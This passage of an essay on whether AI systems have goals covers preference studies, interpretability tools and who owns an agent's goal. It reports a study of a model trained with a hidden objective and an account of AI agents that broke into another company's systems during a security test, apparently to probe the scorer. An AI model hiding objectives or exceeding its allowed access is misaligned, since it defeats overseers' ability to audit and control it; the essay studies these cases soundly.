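Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average value is 1 for *x* and 0 for the alternative, and both variances are 0.5, the model is predicted to choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. They were also less likely to give circular answers, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

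Consistent answers are some evidence of a stable inner state. But in another 2025 study, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express can change greatly with the format of the question. A model may also state a preference without acting on it. A bare language model could give consistent answers because the people whose writing it learned from broadly agree. To show that a model wants something, it would help to find that it gives up something else to get it, in a task where nobody has asked about its preferences.

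### Reading goals from the inside

Researchers can examine every connection in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a living brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using this access to build a "thought logger", a system that would list a machine's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they changed. For a chess program, the log might record that the program had the goal of winning, gave a certain queen move an 80 per cent chance of winning, and therefore adopted the goal of making that move.

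Such a log has to record more than which concepts are active. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a machine, it might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether the machine held it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

Chalmers reviews four existing methods and finds that none can yet do this reliably for goals:

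- **Editing facts.** Researchers have altered a language model so that it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. This shows that they changed something like a belief, but the method doesn't yet apply to desires.
- **Probes.** To train the probe for Othello-GPT, the researchers had to know what was on each square. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need to know already what a system's goals were.
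- **Sparse autoencoders.** These networks break activity down into many separate features, some of which seem to match concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One feature is active when a model flatters the user. It might stand for the goal of flattering people, or it might only reflect a tendency to do so.
- **Written reasoning.** Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often mentions goals. But it can leave out or misstate what actually led to the answer.

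Researchers can get round the difficulty with probes by giving a model a known goal and testing whether others can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, all with access to the model's internal workings and training data. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention a 2026 method called activation oracles, language models that take in a network's activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. These have detected some undesirable tendencies that researchers had introduced by further training. In both cases, however, researchers had produced the tendency on purpose, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to recognise.

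Chalmers is willing to log "generalized" attitudes, which avoids some of the philosophical dispute. A thermostat may not have desires, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he counts both as generalized attitudes. This makes sense if the purpose is to predict what a machine will do. But because even a thermostat would have a log, successfully logging a machine's attitudes would leave open whether it wants anything.

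### When a probe could miss a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard use multiple realisability to argue against trying to find goals with probes. Two systems may both seek cheese through completely different internal mechanisms, so a probe trained to detect the goal in one may miss it in the other. Even a single system might have several mechanisms that lead it to the cheese, and the probe might detect only one.

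To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two clusters, but the position and spread of the clusters differed. They then tested whether two other programs, a simple linear probe and a more flexible one, could identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, neither probe did better than chance.

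In each task, a straight line could separate the two clusters, so the probe's failure was not due to the networks failing to learn.

The experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. A network that sorts points, like AlexNet, doesn't seem to pursue anything. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the failure might come from the kind of probe they used. If goals are roles, as functionalists think, we should not expect two systems with the same goal to have the same pattern of weights. We should instead look for states that play the same role, usually by changing a state and seeing what happens, as the researchers did with Othello-GPT.

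The argument still matters for anyone who hopes to build one goal detector for every machine. A probe that finds nothing may have missed a goal that the system realises in an unfamiliar way. Some goals may also have no single representation. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mouse brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task. They interpret this as showing that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese, though nothing in its brain represents cheese itself.

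### Whose goal it is

If the party planner in Smallville has a goal, it is not obvious what the goal belongs to. The same language model produces the plans of all 25 inhabitants. One wants to give a party and another wants to be mayor, so the model itself can't have both goals in any straightforward sense. There are at least three other candidates: the running program, the character it plays, and the whole system of model, memory and tools.

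List defends a version of the last answer for free will, which he thinks belongs to the whole system that makes choices and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. The same reasoning suggests that the party planner's goal belongs to the model together with the memory file and the program that connects them. If an engineer replaced the model with another company's and the planner went on planning the party, the goal would have survived a change in much of what realised it.

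With an ordinary chatbot, the best candidate for having goals may be a single conversation rather than the network, as in Goldstein and Levinstein's example of the poet and the chess player. One network can run thousands of conversations at once, each with a different aim, and each aim disappears when its conversation ends. Only a tendency that appears in nearly all of the conversations, such as agreeing with the user, would be a good candidate for a goal of the network.

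Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare chatbots to actors playing a role. A model that writes a poisoner's speech doesn't want anyone dead, just as an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne. The comparison is convincing as long as the character can act only within the story. If the system can order real chemicals while playing the poisoner, and it finds a second supplier when the first refuses, something is pursuing a real end. We could still call this a performance, but we would predict the system's next move from the poisoner's goal.

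### Attributing a motive in practice

Investigators already have to make judgements about the goals of AI systems. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security test. METR thought the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

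These two motives could lead to many of the same actions, such as searching the same computers. But an agent that wanted the answers should stop looking once it has them, while one that wanted to understand the scorer should carry on. The judgement is therefore a claim about what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Researchers could test it by safely repeating the situation with the answers in plain view, without having to decide whether the agents felt curious or whether each had its own motive.

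Christopher Summerfield and colleagues urged caution about such interpretations in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and had no clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same risks in AI research. A model's written reasoning makes it more tempting to read human traits into the model, because the text can contain a fluently stated motive whether or not that motive guided the behaviour.

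Their warning is a reason to compare each case with suitable controls, such as the same task with the supposed temptation removed, but not to avoid talk of goals altogether. If an agent keeps finding new ways to the same end after its first attempts fail, leaving the goal out of the explanation can also be a mistake.

### How the views judge the three systems

The table below lists the verdicts that each view most naturally supports. The verdicts in the last column assume an agent that keeps its plans and adjusts them sensibly, which not every existing agent does.

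| View of what a goal requires | DQN | Bare language model | Agent with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern in behaviour | Yes, within its game | Doubtful, because its behaviour varies with the text | Yes |
| The role of desire in common-sense psychology | Doubtful, because it has few other states to interact with | Probably not | Probably |
| The role of desire in human psychology, in scientific detail | No | No | Probably not |
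| A representation that guides action as a desire | Not clearly | It has representations, but no clear desires | Probably, if its stored sentences have meaning |
| Learning from the later results of its actions | Yes | No | Yes, if its model learned from tasks with several steps |
| A body that must maintain itself | No | No | No |
| The brain's causal powers, as Searle understands them | No | No | No |
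| A capacity to feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
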